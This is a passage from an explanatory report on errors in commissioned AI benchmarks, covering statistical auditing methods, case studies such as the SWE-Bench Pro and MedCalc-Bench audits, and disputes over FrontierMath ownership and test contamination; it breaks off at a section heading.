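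HLE-Physics also shows how much depends on finding the right reviewers. Alibaba's specialists couldn't settle most of the physics questions that failed its first stage, so those questions were labeled uncertain. The physicists in the Yale audit classified all 98 of theirs.

### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

One mistake in a long solution is enough to make the final answer wrong. If an expert gets 99% of steps right, a 20-step calculation comes out right 82% of the time and a 50-step calculation only 61% of the time. On an unusual subject, very few people may be able to catch the mistake, which probably explains much of FrontierMath's error rate.

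Selection can then multiply the errors, as in the earlier example of a vendor that keeps only the tasks a strong model fails. If 5% of submitted tasks have a wrong reference answer, which models never match, and models solve 80% of the sound tasks, they fail 5 faulty tasks and 19 sound ones out of every 100. The faulty share of the tasks kept is then 5/24, or 21%. In general, with *w* for the share of submitted tasks that are wrong and *s* for the share of sound tasks that models solve:

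faulty share of the benchmark = w ÷ (w + (1 − w) × (1 − s))

| Sound tasks that models solve | Faulty share of the tasks kept |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

The experts are equally careful in every row, and only the models improve. As they do, they fail fewer of the questions whose expert-written answers are right, so wrong answers account for a larger share of the failures. If a benchmark's owner wants the next version to be as hard as the current one and picks tasks in the same way, a larger share of its answers will be wrong unless review improves at least as fast as the models.

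Humanity's Last Exam fits this pattern. Only about 13,000 of the contributors' 70,000 attempts, or 19%, stumped the models. If 5% of all attempts had wrong reference answers and all of those stumped the models, they would have made up 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers, which is close to the 26% of the published exam that Alibaba's team changed. The match is partly luck, because some attempts were revisions of the same question and the reviewers must have removed some of the errors. But the calculation shows that even careful contributors could have produced an exam with this many faults.

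The calculation also implies that models should do better on questions whose answers have been repaired than on the others, because sound questions had to be very difficult to get into the exam, whereas a question with a wrong answer could be quite easy. Models did do better on the repaired questions, based on the scores that Zhai and colleagues report. Grok 4.1 Fast solved about 24% of the unchanged questions but 43% of the repaired ones, and GPT-5.2 solved about 40% and 52%. Two other things could explain part of this difference. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, some of which are probably broken, and the repairs may favor answers that models tend to give.

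The assumption that models never match a wrong answer is too strong, because a model may well share an author's misconception if it is a common one. If models matched 30% of the wrong answers, the faulty share in the first example would be 16% instead of 21%, because the filter would discard those tasks along with the easy ones. Without a difficulty filter, those tasks stay in the benchmark, and models get credit for wrong answers.

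Prizes for defeating models make this worse, since they pay contributors to keep changing a question until the models fail. Humanity's Last Exam encouraged contributors to adjust a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model had reached the right answer through bad reasoning. This is a sensible way to stop lucky guesses, but each change can introduce a mistake.

### Failed tasks are not a fair sample

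The same arithmetic applies when auditors look only at the tasks a model has failed. Ansari and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the 5,520 in UGPhysics. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 22, and 18 of those were faulty, which is 82% of the failures but only 18% of the sample. Applying the 82% to the whole benchmark would give more than 4,500 faulty questions, while the sample implies a minimum of about 1,000. Similarly, OpenAI found faults in 59% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, but the known minimum for the full set is 16%.

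The share of failures that are on faulty questions rises as models improve, even if the benchmark stays the same. If a later model solved three of the four sound questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, 18 of its 19 failures, or 95%, would be on faulty questions.

If auditors check only the questions that models fail, dividing the faults they find by the full number of questions gives a minimum error rate, because some of the questions that models pass are faulty too. Only 20 of CMT-Benchmark's 50 original problems were sound, yet GPT-5.6 Sol was marked right on an average of about 30 before the repairs. It must have received credit for at least 10 or so faulty problems in a typical run, perhaps by guessing which assumption the problem's writer had left out. An audit of its failures in that run would have found no more than about 20 of the 30 faulty problems.

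To estimate the fault rate for a whole benchmark, auditors also have to check a random sample of the questions the model passed. If they had examined 20 of the 78 UGPhysics questions that the model passed and found one fault, that would suggest about four faults among all 78 and an overall fault rate of 22%, though with so small a sample the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower.

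## How do buyers check the data they receive?

Most of the faults in expert-written answers were found only after the benchmarks had been in use for months or years. A developer can use the same methods to check a delivery before accepting it or reporting a score from it. Checking a random sample of tasks shows roughly how many faults the delivery contains but finds few of them. Searching for suspicious tasks finds more faults but doesn't show how many remain.

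### Random inspection

The simplest check is to have an expert examine a random sample of tasks. If the expert finds no errors in 60 tasks, the buyer can be 95% confident only that the error rate in the full batch is below about 5%, because a large batch with 5% faulty tasks would still yield an error-free sample of 60 about 5% of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). In general, when no errors are found, this limit is about 3 divided by the number of tasks inspected, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 tasks without an error.

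If a buyer samples 50 tasks from a batch of 500 and finds 5 faulty, the best estimate of the batch's error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, or 20 to 105 tasks. A buyer whose contract allows a 2% error rate can reject the batch, because the whole interval is above that limit. A buyer whose contract allows 5% can't be sure the batch exceeds the limit and may need to inspect more tasks. In both cases, correcting the five faulty tasks and accepting the rest would be a mistake, because the 450 uninspected tasks probably contain about 45 more.

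*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) shows that estimates of the error rate become more precise only slowly as more items are inspected. If 5% of a batch of 1,000 items are wrong, inspecting 100 of them gives an estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true rate, and inspecting 200 narrows this to 2.75 points. The paper also reports that the few projects that publish an error rate usually give a single figure with no margin of error.

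All these calculations assume that the inspector notices every fault. If inspectors catch only some, the rule of three becomes:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (tasks inspected × share of faults that inspectors catch)

If an inspector who catches half of all faults finds none in 60 tasks, the buyer can conclude only that the fault rate is probably below 10%. FrontierMath's second reviewers seem to have caught about one in eight faulty problems. At that detection rate, finding no faults in 60 tasks would be compatible with nearly 40% of the batch being faulty. For difficult tasks, a buyer may therefore learn more by checking 30 thoroughly than by checking 100 quickly.

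The calculations also assume that errors are independent, but an expert who misunderstands a rule will probably repeat the mistake. Suppose 25 authors each write 20 tasks, and one of them uses the wrong accounting convention throughout. The batch has a 4% error rate, all from that author, and a random sample of 60 tasks has about a 7% chance of containing none of that author's tasks. A buyer who finds one of the faulty tasks should check the author's other 19 next.

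### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often the buyer only needs to know whether a batch is good enough, not its exact error rate. Acceptance sampling is designed for this decision. The US military first used it to check equipment on delivery, and Klie and colleagues propose it for annotated data. Before inspecting anything, the buyer decides how many items to sample and how many errors to tolerate. If the sample contains more errors than that, the buyer returns the whole batch.

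The table below compares two possible rules for a batch of 500 tasks from which the buyer inspects 60. It gives the chance that the buyer accepts the batch, assuming that inspectors catch every fault.

| True error rate | Accept only if the sample has no errors | Accept if it has up to 3 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 98% |
| 5% | 4% | 65% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 20% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

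Requiring a sample with no errors protects the buyer, but it also rejects nearly three quarters of the batches in which only 2% of tasks are wrong. A vendor would have to charge for the extra checking. The more tolerant rule accepts nearly all good batches, but it also accepts about two thirds of batches with a 5% error rate. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. With a fixed sample size, lowering one raises the other, so a contract should state both.

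A buyer can inspect fewer items on average by checking them one at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a set of news sentences in which 6.4% had faulty labels, under a plan that treated a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. A fixed sample required 585 sentences, while checking one at a time led to a decision after 92 on average. The reduction was smaller, from 682 to an average of 462, for a set of film reviews whose 2% error rate lay between the two limits.

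Checking items one at a time could save many hours of expert work. An average GDPval task takes a professional seven hours, so 60 inspections would take 420 hours if each took as long as the task itself. But this method works only if the buyer has agreed on the stopping rule in advance, because a buyer who keeps sampling until the result looks acceptable will accept too many bad batches.

### Solving the tasks again

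In a blind solve, a second expert works through the task without seeing the reference answer. This catches wrong steps that someone reading the reference solution might accept. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or the task is ambiguous. Buyers can pay for blind solves on a random sample of tasks, or have models attempt every task and send people only those where a model's answer differs from the reference.

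Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how useful it is to flag questions where models disagree with the reference answer. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total. They flagged 1,140 questions where at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and that answer differed from the reference. GPT-5.4, with access to a restricted set of authoritative sources, then checked 998 of them.

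| Verdict on the flagged question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Reference answer right (false alarm) | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both the reference and the models wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One of the wrong reference answers gives 60 bytes as the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct total is 20 + 32 = 52 bytes, the answer most of the models gave.

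Two people independently checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and, after resolving their disagreements, confirmed 46. Of the other four, two were mistakes by GPT-5.4, and two couldn't be decided from the cited evidence. Some of the "wrong" answers are also debatable. For one software flaw, the US vulnerability database lists two official severity assessments, one matching the benchmark's answer and the other matching the models' answer. GPT-5.4 judged the models' answer correct because the flaw's description mentions only a loss of service.

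Even with so many false alarms, the flags save work. Berriche and colleagues found one wrong answer for about every four flags they checked. If 2% of all answers were wrong, someone checking questions at random would need about 50 checks to find one. But a buyer that automatically replaced each flagged answer with the models' choice would have fixed 238 wrong answers and made 653 correct ones wrong.

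The false alarms have several likely causes. Models can share a misconception, and four of the ten were specialised cybersecurity models, most of them small. Instructions can also lead models to the same wrong response. SecEval, which accounts for 216 of the flags, contains many questions with several correct options, but its wording often led models to choose only one. If half the models chose the same option, the question would be flagged even though the answer key was right.

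Disagreement can't reveal a wrong reference answer when models give that same answer or when their answers vary widely. It also can't reveal mistakes in the working behind a correct answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) describes a tax case in which a reference program calculates exemptions for a taxpayer, Alice, and her dependent father. The program counts the father twice and omits Alice, but the total is still the correct $4,000 because each exemption is worth $2,000. The mistake wouldn't affect the score, but it would matter if a developer used the program to calculate other people's taxes or as a training example.

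### Testing the scorer with known answers

A delivery can also include the program or instructions for grading responses. To check these, a buyer can use them to grade correct answers in different formats and deliberately wrong answers, and see whether the grades distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones.

The scorer for one of the tax benchmarks that Xiao and Cai examined deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It marked that response wrong, although the reference answer was $259,487 and the scorer was supposed to allow a 10% difference. Correcting the scorer raised the acceptance rate on the same responses and reference answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models on the 96 test cases.

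Submitting deliberately wrong answers can reveal whether a scorer accepts bad work. In a simulated office task, an agent has to tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. Xiao and Cai submitted replies that gave every manager the right total but the wrong answer about the budget, and the scorer gave the replies full marks.

The software that runs and scores a benchmark can distort the results. RedSage-Bench, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, stops recording a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning and scored 0%. With that setting removed and enough room to finish, it scored 85.9%. Another benchmark's scorer left unreadable responses out of the total, so Gemma-4 scored 100% even though it gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both of them correct.

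These faults take much less work to find than a mistake in a long calculation. A programmer can test the scorer in an afternoon, often without knowing the subject. But testing the scorer doesn't check whether the reference answer is right, because a scorer can work as designed even when the answer it was given is wrong.

### Tasks that strong models fail and weak models pass

Tkachenko and colleagues' rubric method drops criteria that weak models meet more often than strong ones. The same pattern can expose a wrong reference answer. Strong models give the correct answer and lose the point, while weaker ones sometimes match the wrong answer by chance or through a common mistake. The pattern looks like this for six invented models:

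| | Weakest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound task | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Suspicious task | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

One safety benchmark, for example, includes a request in Australian slang for a graphic novel about a scheming "bird" who runs a technology company, where "bird" means a woman. It tests whether a model will write a negative stereotype. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scored better if they misunderstood the slang and wrote about an actual bird.

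Item response theory turns this idea into a calculation. Exam boards have long used it to study both test-takers and questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a curve for each task, which gives the chance that a model of a given ability matches the reference answer:

chance of a match = c + (d − c) × S(a × (ability − b))

S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The number *b* is the task's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the chance changes with ability, *c* is the chance for a very weak model, and *d* is the chance for a very strong one. On a sound task, *d* should be close to 1.

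Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit the curve twice for every task, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0. If the second curve fits the results better, stronger models match the reference answer less often than weaker ones, and they flag the task for review. They applied this method to 114 models and about 21,000 tasks from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious tasks, not counting those with no clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled. One was a question about business etiquette in Japan, where the preferred answer was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

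The 95% figure deserves some caution, partly because GPT-5.4 determined which labels were wrong by weighing other models' judgments, though people also reviewed the top of the list. Most of the tasks came from chat, coding and school mathematics. The only expert-written science questions came from GPQA Diamond. Land and Bikel couldn't easily check these, so they assumed all of them were correct. The result therefore doesn't show how well the method works on the kind of material developers buy from specialists.

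A much simpler method did nearly as well. Land and Bikel ranked tasks by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the reference, and 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. The full calculation is more useful further down the list, where the simple count produces more false alarms.

Both methods need many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 tasks flagged as most suspicious were mislabelled. This share fell to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes. They used a related statistic to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed faults in up to 42 of the 50. Many of these faults were in the scoring. For example, the scoring for one question about the price of ice creams accepted "$7" but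 rejected "$7.00".

Statistical screening is least reliable on new, difficult tasks, where developers most need help. If every model fails a task, there is no pattern to analyse. A trick question can also look mislabelled when weak models answer at random and strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. A buyer with such tasks will probably learn more by having experts solve a sample, and can add statistical screening once enough models have attempted the rest.

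### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

AI agents can now do much of the work of opening a task's files and finding out what is wrong, which none of these methods involves. OpenAI used them to examine SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark developed by the vendor Scale AI. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark on 23 February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It published the results of the examination on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

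An automated filter first checked the instructions, test programs and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways.

In one review, OpenAI had investigator agents work inside each task's code repository, where they could read the surrounding code, run the tests and study how models had failed. Access to the repository matters because conventions in nearby files may clarify a vague instruction. OpenAI ran several independent investigations of each task, and a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. OpenAI judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

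In the other review, five experienced software engineers checked each task. OpenAI trained them on the types of fault and borderline cases. Each engineer formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

The engineers and the agents both sorted the faults into four main types. Two were the narrow and wide tests familiar from SWE-bench Verified. The others were instructions that pointed models toward the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Engineers named tests that checked too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and agents did so in 4.1%. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories that the agents assigned.

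The agents were therefore more cautious than the engineers. No flagged task had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict, so the filter raised few clear false alarms. The 37 flagged tasks missing from the engineers' total were presumably disputed or had only minor faults. The agents were weakest at noticing tests that let bad work through. This is understandable, because an undeserved pass, unlike a failed attempt, leaves no error message to investigate.

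OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share may be higher, since the detailed reviews covered only the flagged tasks. OpenAI could have checked for broken tasks that the filter missed by having engineers examine a random sample of 60 of the 445 unflagged tasks. If they had found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the number of broken tasks missed at no more than about 22.

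The audit also shows that a broken task doesn't always lower a score. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it failed about 144. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks judged broken in the agents' review, or at least 105 of the 249 judged broken by the engineers. Tests that checked too little can't account for all of these passes. The model must also have met some requirements that it hadn't been given, either by guessing correctly or because it had seen the original code in training.

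### Fifty cases for three physicians

OpenAI was able to put five engineers on every suspicious task. Physicians' time is harder to get, so in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used models to decide which cases physicians should see. They examined MedCalc-Bench, a test in which a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a medical risk score. The test's answers came from GPT-4, which extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and from scripts that did the arithmetic, rather than from experts.

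Ye and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro audit each existing answer, showing it how the answer had been derived. They ran the audit five times per case and counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it. They found likely errors in 279 of the 1,047 test cases (26.6%).

Ye and colleagues then had Gemini calculate each score from scratch with web search and a calculator, but without the original answer. They again ran it five times, and in most cases at least four runs had to agree. From the 887 new answers this produced, they estimated that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or couldn't be calculated from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another question asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

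Three physicians worked through 50 cases in which the original and new answers differed greatly. Each case went to one physician, who saw only the notes and the question. The new answers matched the physician's in 37 cases (74%), and the original answers did in 10 (20%).

Those percentages apply only to the most disputed cases. They are strong evidence that the new answers are better than the old ones, but a quarter of the new answers in those cases were still wrong, or at least disputed. The five Gemini runs had usually agreed on the new answers, so agreement between runs of the same model is weak evidence that an answer is right. Ye and colleagues also point out that physicians make mistakes and disagree with each other, which buyers can't detect with only one physician per case.

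The corrections mattered for both testing and training. Several leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new answers than against the old ones. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of answers. On the 50 cases that physicians had checked, the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9% late in training, and the other averaged 38.4%. A developer that pays for faulty training tasks therefore also gets a less accurate model, because the model learns some of the mistakes.

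In its audit, OpenAI only had to decide whether each task was broken. Ye and colleagues also wanted replacement answers, which is harder because an auditor can often prove that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

### Repair or delete?

Deleting a faulty task is quick and can't introduce a new mistake. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, used three model judges to check every question in 15 benchmark sets. It deleted a question only if all three judges found a fault, which removed 5.3% of the questions. It published the deleted questions along with the cleaned sets so others can check the deletions.

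Some of those questions would have been easy to repair. One gave 15 as the number of NATO members, although the alliance now has 32. Correcting the number would have fixed the question, and adding a date would have kept it from becoming outdated again. Deletion also wastes money. If each task in a benchmark costs $2,000 and 30% are faulty, deleting those tasks loses an average of $600 for every task ordered.

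Deleting faulty tasks can also change what a benchmark measures. Long calculations contain more mistakes, so removing every faulty task tends to leave an easier test. Deleting only tasks that a model failed inflates that model's score, as in the Yale physics audit.

Repairing a faulty item keeps the coverage but requires someone who knows the right answer. In some medical cases, Ye and colleagues changed the reference answer to "N/A" because the notes lacked the information needed to calculate the score. Those cases now test whether a model can identify when a score can't be calculated, which may be more useful in a hospital than testing another calculation.

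A buyer can't repair a task when the evidence doesn't support any one answer. Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of records in PolicyGuardBench's test set with identical visible text but conflicting labels. A model that gives the same answer whenever the text is the same must get at least 61 of these records wrong. The conflict doesn't show which label is right, so Xiao and Cai left the cases unresolved. A buyer in this position can return the tasks to the vendor or leave them out of the score until someone finds the missing information.

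A sensible rule is to repair a task when an independent expert can establish the answer, and otherwise set it aside. The buyer should have each repair checked by someone who didn't make it, since the new answer can be wrong too.

### Version numbers and change logs

Once a benchmark changes, old and new scores may no longer be comparable. The amount of work this causes depends on the change. Xiao and Cai distinguish corrections that let evaluators rescore old responses from those that require new responses.

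A wrong reference answer belongs to the first kind. In one tax benchmark, the instructions say to enter zero if a subtraction gives a negative result, but the reference program kept −1,090, so it calculated a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Applying the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Anyone who has kept the models' responses can rescore them against the corrected answers at almost no cost.

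If a task's owner adds missing information to it, every model has to attempt the task again, because the old responses answered a different question. One legal task, for example, left out the table of tax rates needed to complete it. Rerunning an older model can be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it, which is a good reason to keep the original version of the task alongside the new one.

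The owner also has to state which version a score refers to. MedCalc-Bench has had versions 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but academic and industry comparisons kept using 1.0. Ye and colleagues think Anthropic probably used version 1.0 for the scores it published when it launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. A reader who compared those scores with results from a later version could credit the model for an improvement that came from corrections to the answer key.

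A change log helps prevent this. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI records each change to how it runs the benchmark. In the entry for 6 March 2026, it describes changes to the tools it gives OpenAI's models, says existing scores should not be affected, and raises the version number to 2.0.3. For a commissioned benchmark, the log should also list which tasks changed and whether the change was to the request, the reference answer or the scorer. Buyers should ask for such a log in the contract, because a vendor that sells the same tasks to several developers may hear about a fault from only one of them.

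### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Any model used to find faults in the data may share the mistakes of the model being tested, especially if both come from the same developer. Suppose that two models, A and B, each answer 90 of 100 tasks correctly, and that all the reference answers are right. A checker closely related to A makes the same mistakes as A on six tasks that B answered correctly. If the buyer changes those six reference answers to match the checker's, A's score rises to 96 and B's falls to 84.

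The same bias also hides real faults. If a reference answer is wrong and the checker makes the same mistake, it won't flag the task. Model A then still gets credit for the wrong answer, while a better model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Using checkers from different companies helps more than running one model repeatedly. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4 graded the responses and was also one of the models tested, so Berriche and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade about 437,000 responses from the other nine models. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of them. This is reassuring about the grading, which mostly meant comparing a response with a reference answer. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5.4's search for wrong reference answers, where a shared misconception would do more damage. The main safeguard for that search was the human check of 50 verdicts.

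Land and Bikel had a similar problem, because GPT-5.4 both took the tests and judged which labels were wrong. When they removed it from the panel of 114, the ranking of suspicious tasks barely changed. They acknowledge that this check doesn't rule out a bias that the other models share, which is quite possible when developers train on much of the same text.

Experts can avoid being swayed by a model's judgment if they reach their own before seeing it. OpenAI's engineers and the physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench did this, but the physics auditors could see an AI-written review from the start. It also helps to require evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a failing program, a passage in the tax code or a calculation that a person can repeat.

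Reviewers may also find fault too readily if they know that a model has flagged every task they review. A buyer can mix in randomly chosen unflagged tasks without identifying them. If reviewers call many of these broken, either the reviewers are too strict or the model missed many broken tasks, and checking those tasks again will show which.

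## Who owns a commissioned test, and can it be kept out of training data?

The company that pays for a test usually owns it, so it can see the questions and answers used to score its own model. This became a public issue in January 2025, when outsiders learned that OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it had just announced a record score.

### The FrontierMath contract

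OpenAI commissioned 300 problems from Epoch AI on terms given in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and could see all the solutions except those to a set of 50, which Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

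Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but got an answer only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model, on 20 December. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of the benchmark, and o3 solved just over 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, also dated 20 December, thanked OpenAI for its support but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

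To keep the problems secret, Epoch AI had the mathematicians who wrote them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them into online tools such as Google Colab. Most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A contractor on the project made the arrangement with OpenAI public in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

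Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder and that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI said in a later clarification that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the mathematicians didn't know the company's name, but many of them didn't know that any AI company was involved, which the terms don't explain.

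### What a buyer can do with the answers

Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch AI had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. One reader told Epoch AI to get it in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company kept it, and developers often train on data without noticing. A written promise would still be worth having, because breaking it would carry a legal risk and give a whistleblower something definite to report.

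The AI critic Gary Marcus called the o3 presentation "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered when Meyer (2025) reported the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on held-out problems. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because both the model and the problem set had changed since December.

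Several people on LessWrong were more worried about a use that the promise didn't cover. A developer that holds a test can run it on many experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. No test question enters the training data, but the finished model has still been fitted to the test. Some of the gain is luck. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions on 300 problems, and each version can solve about a quarter of them, each score will have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be almost 5 points above that version's true level.

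OpenAI's rivals could only submit finished models to Epoch AI and get one score back, so they couldn't do this. One commenter who explained these objections still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because it informed the public about how quickly models were improving.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states the split when it reports scores. OpenAI kept its ownership and exclusive access.

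### Scores on the held-out problems

Before the corrections of June 2026, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should have done better on those problems than on the ones Epoch AI held out. The results below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its report on GPT-5.4.

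| Model and tier | OpenAI had the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never received. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems are therefore probably easier, which makes the comparison less reassuring because an easier held-out set can hide some benefit from memorised answers. Testing a model from a rival company that has seen none of the solutions would help, because if it showed the same gap, the gap would come from the problems themselves.

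On Tiers 1–3 the gap goes the other way. Epoch AI notes that it isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out solutions it would have to be very large to be significant. The true difference could be anything from about 5 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points against them. For a model that solves a share *p* of the problems, the smallest gap that stands out from chance is roughly:

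smallest visible gap ≈ 2 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/shared problems + 1/held-out problems))

Under the original plan of 250 shared problems and 50 held out, a model that solves half of them would need a gap of about 15 points between its scores on the two sets before chance became an unlikely explanation. A leak that raised the score on the shared problems by 10 points would usually go unnoticed.

The latest scores are harder to attribute to leaked solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, which now has 41 private problems. If the score covers all of them, Astra missed about one, so it solved nearly every problem that Epoch AI held out. If OpenAI ran the test only on its own share of the problems, the score is no evidence about whether leaked solutions helped.

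### Files that belong to someone else

FrontierMath consists of newly invented problems, so the contract could settle who owned them. Ownership is harder to settle for tasks built from office files. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese suppliers buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to build simulated workplaces. One supplier, Humanlaya, looks for companies that had about 100 people at their peak, since their emails and chats show how a business ran. Such a company's clients and former staff may have rights in those emails, and a bankruptcy administrator could sell the same archive to a second vendor unless the contract forbids it.

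A lawsuit filed in California in April 2026 accuses Mercor of training its clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in this and related suits (Bindley 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*, an extract from The Wall Street Journal). A buyer with a contract granting it ownership of a test may therefore still face a claim from a company it has never dealt with.

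### How private tasks get out

The simplest way for a test to get into training data is to be published, as SWE-bench Verified was. Even if a task is kept secret, its answer may already be public. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed.

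The buyer's own staff can also contaminate a model by accident, for example by copying the wrong folder. A developer may store commissioned tests on the same systems as commissioned training data, often in the same format. *First Proof* (2026), which presents a set of research-level mathematics questions, points out that FrontierMath's automatically gradable answers also suit reinforcement learning.

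Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers also sends the developer the questions. Epoch AI once had technical trouble with its usual setup and ran GPT-5.2 Pro through the ChatGPT website instead. That gave OpenAI the text of the 20 Tier 4 problems it did not already have, though not the solutions. In other runs the models could search the web, so parts of a problem may have reached a search engine too. To exploit such prompts, a developer would have to find them in its logs and then pay experts, or use a strong model, to solve them.

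Some services promise "zero data retention", meaning they don't store prompts. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, report that several providers broke this promise, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, removed 125 listings that advertised it. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought it somewhat unlikely that OpenAI would search its logs for test questions, because its employees would object and might talk to the press. That is a reasonable guess about deliberate misuse, but employees' objections offer less protection against an automated process that turns stored conversations into training data.

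A vendor can leak a test without giving anyone a copy. If it writes 500 tasks for one developer's private test, it can have the same experts write 500 similar ones, with new names and figures, for another developer to train on. Buyers also produce variants. According to an article in 虎嗅网, a developer may turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. A search for exact matches would miss all these variants, yet a model trained on them has an advantage that its developer may not know about. The same article repeats unconfirmed reports that some Chinese companies buy questions to raise their leaderboard scores.

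### The Mercor breach

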